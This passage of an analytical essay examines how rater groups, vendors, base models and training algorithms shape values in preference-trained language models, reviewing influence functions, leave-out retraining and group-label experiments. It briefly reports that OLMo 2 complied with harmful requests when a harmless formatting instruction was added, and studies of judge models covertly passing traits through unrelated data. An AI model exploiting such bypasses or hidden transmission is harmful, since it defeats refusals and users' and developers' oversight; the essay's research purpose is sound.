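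The dataset can't settle this because it has no items that belong to two parts, such as coding questions in Korean, so the two vendors never labelled the same kind of item. The difference could also affect training. NVIDIA left ties out when it trained its reward models, so a pool of raters who choose ties more often will lose more of its labels.

The raters' instructions also differed. NVIDIA asked the multilingual raters to penalise answers in the wrong language and the code raters to check for comments and coding style. Even small differences in how a task is presented can affect a trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested five versions of one task for labelling hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and models trained on the resulting labels performed differently. The version with all the questions about a tweet on one screen produced the worst models for offensive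 language and the best for hate speech.

The same instructions may affect different annotators differently. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models as annotators and found that the same change in task design could move their labels in opposite directions. It warns that when a design affects groups differently, a difference between groups may come from the design. This matters to anyone who reads the labels as a record of the groups' opinions, but it may not matter to a developer, since a pool effect is defined under particular instructions.

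Language can change the answers raters see, even when the prompts are translations of each other. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) put everyday prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. So if Americans rate English answers and Indians rate Hindi ones, the two groups may be choosing from different ranges of opinion. Bilingual raters in India could help separate the effect of language from that of country.

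### Pay, timing and the model being rated

The labelling platform that Zhang and colleagues used for their own dataset paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the rater's education and country. Under a fixed pay scale like this, two raters with the same education and country earn the same, so no analysis of the dataset can separate the effect of a country's pay from the country's other effects. A developer choosing between pools can ignore this because it would pay each pool its usual rate, but a researcher making a claim about nationality itself can't.

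Time of day can affect which items raters get if the queue of work changes. Raters in Manila and Chicago mostly work at different hours, and if they can choose their own tasks, those who start later may get the long or unpleasant ones that others left.

Over a longer period, the model changes too. A developer might start with American raters and add Indian raters later. Early on, the less cautious answer is plainly dangerous in 40% of items, and everyone rejects it. Raters split evenly on the rest, so the Americans choose the cautious answer 70% of the time. By the time the Indian raters start, the model has improved and only 10% of items contain a dangerous answer. The Indian raters hold the same views as the Americans, but they choose the cautious answer 55% of the time and so seem 15 points less cautious. The developer may also have revised its instructions in the meantime.

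### Raters' psychological state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's state of mind is another source of bias. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but no direct evidence that it has happened to preference raters, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

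Strain from disturbing material could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers who move between moderation and preference labelling might carry the strain from one to the other, or the preference items themselves might deal with abuse or self-harm. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state shifts their choices by δ, the overall split shifts by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels were affected and the shift were 15 points, an even split would become 53% to 47%. A larger dataset would not average this away, because the shift is always in the same direction. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

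A firm may send distressing work mainly to its office in one country. Any shift in ratings caused by the work would then look like a national trait.

Since datasets rarely record raters' states, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes, such as time on task, gaps between judgements and the share of sensitive prompts a rater has recently seen. Their hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions. The most direct of its five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Only companies have the data to test this, and even they would find it hard to separate exposure from topic, because someone who has just rated ten prompts about self-harm is likely to get another. Comparing how raters with different recent work judge the same neutral items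 would help.

The planned pilot study would have three successive versions of Tülu 3 answer 200 prompts, five times each, and measure how validating the answers are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the study can test their measurements but not the cause. GPT-4o provided preference ratings for Tülu 3, so any strain among human raters could have affected those ratings only indirectly.

### What adjustment can fix

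Researchers can allow for many of these differences if they have the right records and if the groups' work overlapped:

| What differs between groups | What an adjustment needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or difficulty | The type of each item | One group never rated some type |
| Language | Raters who judge items in both languages | Each group works in one language |
| Vendor or instructions | Both vendors, or both sets of instructions, within each group | Each group has its own |
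| Pay | Similar raters on different rates | Country and education fix the rate |
| Time, project stage or model version | Dates, version numbers and a period when both groups worked | One group replaced the other |
| Psychological state | Each rater's earlier tasks and breaks | Only one group did distressing work |

Two groups may overlap only slightly in the kinds of items they rated. In the 28-point example, group A rated only 100 creative items. To match a dataset that is half medical and half creative, each of those labels has to count five times, which makes A's 1,000 labels about as informative as 360 equally weighted labels. Even 360 is too high if only a few raters made those 100 choices.

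If group A had rated no creative items, the data would not show how it judges them. A standard regression would still produce an estimate, usually by assuming that any gap between the groups is the same on every type of item. With no gap on medical items, the estimated gap would be zero on creative items too. The assumption might be right, but the data provide no evidence for it, and the software may give no warning. If A had rated only medical items and B only creative ones, even the regression could not separate the effect of the group from the effect of the type of item.

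Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. When a system sends harder questions to a larger model, the larger model can look worse than it is. Labelling firms have the same reason to send their hardest items to their best-qualified raters. When the data and the stated assumptions do not determine an effect, Frauen and colleagues recommend two kinds of analysis.

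One of them, partial identification, gives bounds like the earlier ones for unanswered surveys. Suppose A rated only medical items, and the target is an even mix of medical and creative items. A's overall rate of cautious choices could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how A would have rated the creative items. B's rate is 60%, so the gap is between −20 and +30 points. If the researcher assumes that the groups differ by at most 10 points on creative items, the range narrows to between −5 and +5.

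Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. For example, group A's rate of cautious choices might still be 5 points higher than group B's after adjustment for topic, and the researcher might suspect that A got more questions about severe symptoms. If severe symptoms raise the rate of cautious choices by 20 points, their share of A's items would have to be 25 percentage points higher than their share of B's to account for the whole gap. Someone who knows how the firm assigned its work can judge whether that is plausible.

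It is better to create the overlap in advance, ideally by assigning items at random. In both PRISM and HH-RLHF, only one person rated each prompt. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, includes 2,582 prompts that at least 10 people rated. The researchers chose some of the opening prompts, but the annotators wrote the rest and every later message, so even conversations that began with the same prompt soon diverged.

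Shared items are also of little use if the answers are too alike. Across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, an average of only 15% of sets of four answers included one that leaned towards traditional values when the answers were sampled in the ordinary way. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and all four answers are secular, religious and secular raters may well choose the same one. The study would then find no difference between the groups, even though the religious raters might have preferred an answer that mentioned faith.

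## Tracing a model's behaviour back to a training stage and to particular labels

Even after researchers make every adjustment for who rated what, two groups may still label the same items differently. That difference may have changed the model, or it may have been lost at a later step between labelling and the model's behaviour. Researchers can narrow this down by measuring the model's values before and after each training stage, then looking for the labels responsible within the stage where the values changed.

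### Values before and after each stage

A model might give the left-leaning answer to 52 of 100 contested questions after pretraining, 60 after training on example answers and 61 after training on preference labels. The people who compared answers to produce those labels could explain only one point of the nine-point increase, because the other eight came before the developer used their labels.

The pool effect could be large even if the training stage seems to have done almost nothing. If the developer's labels took the model from 60 to 61, and another pool's labels would have taken it from 60 to 55, the pool effect is 6 points. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, shows when the values changed under the labels the developer used, but not what other labels would have done.

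In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through these stages. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from the PRISM prompts, to successive checkpoints and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on example answers had large effects, often very early. On immigration, one small Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when the examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When they came from Alpaca, a machine-written set, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 15 points.

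Further training on two common preference datasets usually changed the models' stances little. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is too strong for some of their results. On climate change, one dataset raised the share of supportive responses by 20 points with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and by 27 with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. But they explain well why most changes were small. The chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in style or length. If both answers support immigration, a rater who opposes it can't express that by choosing between them.

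To test the explanation, a model was used to write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always labelled as the preferred one, DPO raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, while PPO left it unchanged with the same labels. The likely reason is that PPO penalises moving away from the starting model, since weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. The influence of a pool of raters therefore also depends on the training algorithm.

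### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Pretraining can also influence the later stages through the reward model. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it may already favour some answers before it is trained on any preference labels.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such inherited preferences in 10 leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score a list of nouns as possible answers to 54 prompts, then compared the rankings. Half the prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. Psychologists had sorted the nouns into agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

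When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were of medium size. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. So Llama's preference for agency is only relative to Gemma's, since the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words in their top ten.

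The reversal is important evidence because a model might score a word highly for reasons unrelated to the question. Christian and colleagues also compared words about authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so those results are harder to interpret as differences in values.

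Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, although three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The researchers found the same pattern in the underlying language models, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama that had only been pretrained. They also compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model up to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" was relatively more probable under Llama and "Love" under Gemma.

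The public reward models had learned from various datasets, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, starting from small Llama and Gemma models and using the same preference data and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap.

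The gap persisted in two cases. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the other two after training on more than 100,000 pairs. A striking gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the model's values too.

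The figure of 100,000 is a rough guide because it comes from a few dataset sizes, two base models and one-word answers to a single prompt. Christian and colleagues fixed their random seeds, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the gap would vary with other seeds. They also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot.

### A base-model effect beside a rater effect

It is tempting to conclude from these results that raters matter little. But the two reward models learned from the same labels, so the comparison holds the raters' influence fixed and cannot measure it. An invented example, with scores on some test of values, shows what is missing:

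| | Labels from pool A | Labels from pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama | 60 | 54 |
| Built on Gemma | 50 | 44 |

Christian and colleagues' experiment is a comparison down one column, where the gap of 10 is a base-model effect. The pool effect is the gap along a row, which is 6 here. With the same first column, the pool effect would be zero if the second column were 60 and 50, and 30 if it were 30 and 20. The pool effect could also differ between rows, because the same change of raters may move one base model more than another.

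The narrowing gap suggests that preference data have an influence. During training, scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based one. Something in the data moved both models towards a common position. It may have been the labels, the choice of items or the style of the answers, but nothing in the experiment links it to who the raters were.

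The formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which reweights the starting model by e^(reward/β), shows how the two effects combine. (A large β means a strong penalty here, but Christian and colleagues write e^(β × reward), so in their paper it means a weak one.) For any two answers, taking logarithms gives

log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + (r_A − r_B)/β

The base model supplies the first term. It also affects the second, because the reward model has a base model of its own.

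Suppose one starting model outputs "freedom" 75% of the time and "love" 25%, and another does the reverse. Both are then trained with a reward model that scores "love" 1 point above "freedom", with β at 0.5. The reward subtracts 2 from the log-odds of "freedom" in both models. The first model now outputs "freedom" 29% of the time and the second 4%. The labels moved the first model by 46 percentage points and the second by 21, although the reward was the same. So two companies could hire the same raters and still release chatbots that differ in how often they give each answer. With β at 0.1, the reward would subtract 10 from the log-odds, and both models would almost always output "love".

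A researcher can also solve the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO. With checkpoints from before and after a training stage, the researcher can then compute an implied reward that shows which answers the stage favoured, even if the developer never released its reward model. Christian and colleagues used the same idea to compare Llama with Gemma, as if one were a trained version of the other. They gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use, because the implied reward can be huge for words that both models almost never use.

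For *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). Each model chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be either.

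Models trained on UltraFeedback, a machine-labelled dataset, gave more weight to being informative, while those trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dataset, gave more weight to being kind. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Qwen's base model was more informative than Llama's, and this gap remained after training on either dataset.

This resembles the invented table, except that the columns are datasets rather than pools of raters. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. The PPO runs also used the same ready-made reward model for both datasets, so each dataset's labels could directly affect those runs only through an earlier step, in which the researchers trained each model to imitate the winning answers.

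*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) is the study behind the MIT News report on left-leaning reward models. The researchers wrote 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements with help from GPT-3.5, and three public reward models scored the left-leaning ones higher on average. The researchers then trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. Eleven of the 12 combinations still favoured the left-leaning statements, which raised the question of where reward models get their politics.

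Fulay and colleagues tested whether a simple model using only short runs of words would show the same lean. It did for only one of the four datasets, which suggests that wording was part of the explanation for that dataset. They did not determine the cause. Pretraining is now a plausible candidate, but all their reward models started from one family, Pythia, so they could not compare base models from different families. Their result does not rule out that preference labels add to the lean.

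### How influence functions work

Once a researcher knows that a training stage changed the model's values, the next step is to find the labels responsible. The most direct test of a single label is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. Testing every label this way takes one more training run than there are labels (*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025), or 100,001 runs for 100,000 labels.

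Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the answers from a single trained model. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n labels. Instead of deleting label i, add a small extra weight ε to its loss, ℓᵢ, and ask how the best θ moves.
2. The extra weight pushes θ in the direction that reduces ℓᵢ. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ records how ℓᵢ changes with each parameter.
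3. The other labels resist, because moving θ raises their losses. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that records how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. Combining the two, θ moves at a rate of −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ per unit of extra weight.
4. Deleting a label means changing its weight by −1/n. Multiplying the movement in θ by ∇V, the rate at which the measured value V changes with the parameters, gives the estimate.

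The result is

change in V from deleting label i ≈ (1/n) × ∇V · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

A reward model with only one parameter shows how good the approximation can be. The parameter is the gap in reward between answers A and B, and 100 raters have judged this pair, with 70 choosing A. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.847, where the curvature of the average loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A label for A has a gradient of −0.3, so the approximation predicts that deleting one will change the gap by −0.3/(100 × 0.21), or −0.0143. The true change is −0.0144. A label for B is less probable under the model and has a larger gradient, 0.7. The approximation predicts that deleting one will raise the gap by 0.0333, and the true increase is 0.0339.

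Now suppose that 20 of the 30 labels for B came from one group of raters. The sum of their individual influences predicts that deleting all 20 would raise the gap by 0.67. Deleting them actually raises it by 1.10, to the logarithm of 70/10. The sum misses about two-fifths of the effect because each label for B matters more as others are removed, while each individual estimate assumes that the other 19 are still there.

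In a large model, labels can also be redundant. If a thousand labels all train the model to favour caution, deleting all of them may remove the preference even though deleting any one changes almost nothing. Adding up the influence of each label is therefore a poor way to estimate the effect of deleting a whole group's labels, especially when the group is large and its members agree.

The mathematics also assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Researchers have extended the method to groups of data points, but according to *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025), applying it to deep learning at all remains a serious challenge.

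### Influence functions on preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They trained only a small add-on to the model, but it had 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have had nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that needs only the gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

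In their main test, they used 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer in one version, and 4.17% to favour the more flattering answer in another. The value V was the reward model's loss on a separate validation set, in which the winning answers were short or free of flattery. They treated labels that increased this loss as suspect.

When one reversed label and one unaltered label were picked at random, the reversed one had the more suspicious score 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60%. The scores help decide which labels to check first, but they don't reliably identify the reversed ones. A detector this accurate might catch 70% of the labels reversed for length while also flagging 25% of the rest, and only about one in six flagged labels would be reversed.

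Min and colleagues also looked for errors in the original data. People who reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct. Using such scores to clean a dataset, as *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) does to build stronger reward models, may therefore remove correct labels. A label that conflicts with the validation set may be a mistake, or it may record the view of an annotator who disagrees with whoever assembled that set.

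The choice of validation set matters greatly. When Min and colleagues drew the validation set from a different dataset, their detection score for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.62, not far above chance. In another experiment, they used influence scores to bring one labeller's priorities closer to an expert's. Both were simulated with formulas that gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

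Min and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but a researcher could adapt their method to do so. V would be the average reward gap between left- and right-leaning answers to a set of contested questions. The researcher would score each label's influence on V, average the scores for each rater, and compare the groups' averages, treating each rater, not each label, as one observation. The comparison would have to adjust for which items each group rated, since a group that rated more political questions would have more influence on V whatever its opinions.

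Even then, the result would be a prediction about the reward model. Min and colleagues explain that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with the model's size, and that measuring the actual error would take too much computation. To find out whether the labels changed a chatbot's behaviour, the researcher would have to remove them and retrain.

### Leaving out a group's labels and retraining

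To measure how one group's labels affect a model's values, a researcher can train one model on all the labels and another from the same starting point without that group's labels, then compare their values. The researcher should also train a third model without an equal number of labels chosen at random from the same kinds of items, because having less data can change a model regardless of who supplied it. If the model scores 64 with all the labels, 61 without those of raters over 60, and 63.5 without a random set of the same size, the older raters' labels account for 2.5 points beyond the effect of losing data.

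Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, came close to this with OLMo 2, an open model whose developer published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They first identified the stage, finding that after DPO, but not before, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. This happened 7.63% of the time on their test prompts.

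They then ranked the 378,341 preference pairs by how closely each one's effect on the model's internal activity resembled the change in behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining lowered the rate to 2.86%. Removing random pairs left it between 6.67% and 8.18%, so the top-ranked pairs did matter. Reversing the labels of the top 30,000 lowered the rate further, to 1.66%. Xiao and Aranguri describe this as a 78% reduction, but reversing 30,000 random labels also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Relative to that rate, the reduction is 67%.

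The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, some of which had written a disproportionate share of the winning answers among the top-ranked pairs. The researchers also removed every pair from the four most over-represented models, which brought the rate down to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on the ranking method. The same procedure would work with groups of raters in place of models. But the researchers picked these four models because they already looked responsible, and they did not report removing four models at random for comparison.

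A ranking based on gradients, which is closely related to influence functions, gave a less consistent result. Removing the top 3,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.75%, and removing 12,000 lowered it to 3.10%, but with 30,000 removed, it was 5.78%. Since removing more of the supposedly harmful pairs increased the rate, either the scores further down the list were wrong or the pairs' effects depended on which others remained.

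Leaving a group out also answers a different question from the pool effect. Suppose groups X and Y each judge the same pair 5,000 times, and 70% of each group prefer answer A. Leaving out X's labels doesn't change the fitted reward gap, and neither does leaving out Y's. It would be wrong to conclude that neither group had any influence, since together they supplied all of it. The test measures what a group adds to the labels that remain. To estimate a pool effect, someone else has to label the items the group labelled. (Some researchers have instead trained a separate model on each group's labels.)

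Training runs also vary by chance. If runs that differ only in their random seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. A shift of 1.5 points after removing a group's labels then can't be attributed to those labels, because two runs on identical labels would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 1.5 points would require nearly 30 runs with the group's labels and as many without them.

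Xiao and Aranguri's random removals give limited evidence of variation between training runs. Their rates of 6.67% and 8.18% differ by more than expected from the published margins of about half a point, which reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between runs.

Researchers can reduce the noise in a comparison between two runs by giving both the same starting weights, prompts and random numbers. Some of the chance movement is then common to both runs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) paired runs with the same starting weights and prompts but different AI judges. The standard deviation of the movement that both runs shared was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect they were looking for, so many of their effects would have been very hard to detect without pairing.

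### Where the trail breaks

Everything so far assumes that each label can be traced to the person who gave it. If a dataset has no rater identifiers, a researcher can still find influential labels but cannot add up their influence by rater or by group. If it has random codes for raters but no demographic information, the researcher can find that five people account for most of a change in the model's behaviour, but not whether those five share any demographic traits.

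Majority voting removes information even when the developer knows who took part. Say five raters judge an item, two of them are over 60, and both vote with the majority. If the vote was 5–0, leaving out the older raters makes it 3–0 and the label stays the same. If it was 3–2, leaving them out makes it 1–2 and the label reverses. If the dataset records only the winning label, its entry is the same in both cases. To leave out a group properly, the researcher needs the individual votes to recount them without that group.

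When training has several rounds, deleting a group's first-round labels and retraining on everything else doesn't fully remove the group's influence, because a model trained on those labels wrote the second-round answers. Removing it completely would mean generating new answers and paying people to rate them. Influence functions also miss this influence, because they treat the answers as fixed and estimate only the effect of the labels.

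When labels come from AI feedback, tracing them leads to another model. In the OLMo 2 data, GPT-4o, not a human rater, graded the answers against a rubric, and the highest-scoring answer was labelled as preferred. Xiao and Aranguri could trace the unwanted behaviour to particular pairs, many of which wrongly favoured compliance over refusal, and to the models that wrote the answers. Tracing the labels further back would require the data on which OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which are private.

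The hardest traits to trace are those that pass through data with no apparent connection to them. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second model on the sequences. That model sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although its training data contained no mention of them.

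The effect seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in open models trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same hidden instructions in training and testing. In one setting, a model trained on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the effect there also depends on LoRA.

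Later studies found that a judge's choices can also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased model write number sequences and a judge model biased towards a particular animal choose between them. Training the first model on these choices tended to shift its preference towards that animal, and a second round sometimes strengthened the effect. The researchers chose each winner by how much more probable it was under the biased judge than under a neutral copy, which isolates the bias far more than ordinary labelling would.

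Kim and Choi removed that advantage by using one judge's full scores, as a developer might. The trait still passed to the model in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals. The effects were small. A mid-sized effect changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in many cases they found no change in the model's answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

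None of these studies involved human raters, and there is little reason to expect people to pass on their politics through number sequences. The mechanism seems to depend on the judge and the trained model being closely related, so it matters mainly when a company uses one of its own models to label data for the next. A judge with a political lean might then pass some of it on through labels for programming questions, and a researcher who examined only the political items would miss it. The researcher could check for this by having a judge from another model family label the same items, retraining the model on those labels, and seeing whether the lean changes.

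## Experiments that trained models on different groups' labels

The most direct way to test whether a difference between groups of raters carries over to a trained model is to train a separate model on each group's labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using labels from 1,095 people they recruited in the United States and Germany through the crowdwork platform Prolific.

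Each participant rated five items drawn at random from a pool of about 1,760. Each item paired a prompt about gender with one answer. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety training wrote the answers, some under instructions to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that an answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotyped. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality, or 27,375 in all.

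The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on women's and men's toxicity ratings, and on the emotional-awareness ratings of liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants. Both sides of each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, giving toxicity a number from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness a yes or no. The last column gives the average difference over the seven models:

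| Comparison | Participants' ratings | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 0.82 times women's | Women's labels gave a score 0.035 lower (p = 0.002) |
| Liberals and conservatives, emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 1.27 times liberals' | Liberals' labels gave a score 0.049 higher (p = 0.010) |
| White and Black participants, emotional awareness | Black participants' odds were 1.44 times White participants' | White participants' labels gave a score 0.046 higher (p = 0.001) |

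Ali and colleagues describe the first odds ratio, 0.82, as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 50% of women agree that an answer is toxic, this ratio means that about 45% of men do. If 20% of women agree, about 17% of men do. Likewise, "44% more emotionally aware" could mean that 59% of Black participants agree when 50% of White participants do. *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Ali, Kocak and colleagues, reports group differences from the same 1,095 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

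The experiment comes much closer to measuring a pool effect than the comparisons of models with survey respondents. All the participants had the same definitions and rated items drawn from the same set, so a labelling firm could not give one group harder items. The answers took openly different stances, which gave raters with different views something to disagree about. The analysis of the ratings included a separate term for each participant, so it did not count five ratings from one person as ratings from five people.

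Even with random assignment, the groups didn't necessarily rate the same items. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness, enough to cover about a third of the pool. If the White subset was the same size, only about 185 items, or one in ten, would have had ratings from both groups, and the two sets of models would have learned mostly from different answers. This shouldn't favour either group systematically, but it adds to the chance variation between the two sets of models.

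### Seven models, one set of raters

The p-values in the table come from treating the seven models as seven small studies and pooling their results. This is a reasonable way to test whether the difference would appear in an eighth model, and it allows for some of the seed variation, since each model had its own training runs. But all seven models learned from the same women and men. If those women happened to be unusually strict, all seven models would reflect it, and training more models would make the result look more certain without correcting for this.

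The p-value for the White and Black comparison implies a standard error of about 0.014. Suppose the difference between models trained on two randomly chosen groups of raters has a standard deviation of 0.02, regardless of the raters' race. Because the seven models share this variation, averaging over them doesn't reduce it. The standard error becomes √(0.014² + 0.02²), or 0.024, and the difference of 0.046 is no longer significant at the 5% level. The smallest standard deviation that would remove significance is 0.019 for this comparison, 0.016 for the political comparison and 0.014 for the gender comparison.

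Nobody knows whether the real variation is that large. The researchers could have estimated it by splitting the raters at random, training on each half and seeing how much the models differed, but they report no such control. So the experiment shows that these particular sets of labels produced different models, and leaves open whether other raters from the same groups would have done so. (The next section considers how many sets of raters would be enough.)

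The paper's supplement contains a rough check on the method. The researchers gave each trained model 1,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and raters' judgements of toxicity should hardly affect the answers. Models trained on women's toxicity labels scored 0.8 percentage points higher on average than those trained on men's, and did better in five of the seven cases. If the seven cases are treated as independent studies, the average difference is about two standard errors from zero, but this is not a good reason to conclude that women's labels taught the models more facts. The average differences for politics and race were close to zero, though individual pairs of models differed by up to 2.9 points in either direction.

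The seven models are also a narrow sample. All of them had their safety training removed or never had any, at least three came from the Llama family, and one was the model that had written the answers. Two scored no better than chance on the four-option general-knowledge questions. A commercial chatbot is much less toxic to begin with, so it might respond differently to training on the same labels.

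### Who was in each group

Even if the differences recurred with new raters, they may not be due to race or politics. Germans made up 48% of the participants. If all 138 Black participants lived in the United States, at least 42% of the White participants must have lived in Germany. Comparing White with Black participants would then partly mean comparing Germans with Americans.

The political comparison probably has a milder version of this problem. The sample included 193 Republicans but only 84 supporters of Germany's two main right-wing parties, the CDU/CSU and the AfD. The left-wing groups were almost equal in size, with 281 Democrats and 266 supporters of the Greens, the Left and the SPD. Ali and colleagues do not report matching the training subsets on country or language.

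Country had no significant association with any of the five ratings after controlling for the other traits, so the imbalance may have done little harm. Language is a more serious concern because German participants read machine translations of the answers, which may seem warmer or ruder than the originals even if the meaning is the same. These differences are part of a pool effect but need to be removed from a trait effect, which is hard to do with 138 people, particularly since the Black participants also differed in age, gender and politics.

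Routine quality checks may also have changed the groups. The researchers removed about 25% of recruits because they failed attention questions, finished in under five minutes or gave suspiciously uniform ratings. If the checks removed more people from one group than another, the remaining members may have been less typical of that group.

The researchers also used the survey results to choose their comparisons. They tested gender on toxicity, and politics and race on emotional awareness, because the ratings differed significantly for those combinations. They left out age because it had no consistent effect on either quality. Some of the selected differences are likely to be larger in this sample than in the population. Because the models learned from the same sample, a quirk in these people's ratings could both lead the researchers to a comparison and produce a difference between the models.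 Such a quirk would not explain why two of the three differences between models went in the opposite direction from the ratings.

### How generous raters could make a colder model

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, but the models trained on their labels scored lower on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encoded the groups' preferences, but they do not explain this reversal.

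Part of the explanation is that DPO trains on pairs of answers, while the participants rated answers one at a time. The researchers made the pairs by treating the better-rated answer as preferred and the worse-rated one as rejected. If one group gives every answer an extra point, its average rises but the order of the answers stays the same. A group's generosity alone therefore does not lead DPO to make a model warmer.

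The scale ends at five, however, and this gives generosity a way to weaken the labels. Suppose strict raters give a warm answer 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and a cold answer 2, 3 or 4. Generous raters add one point wherever the scale allows it:

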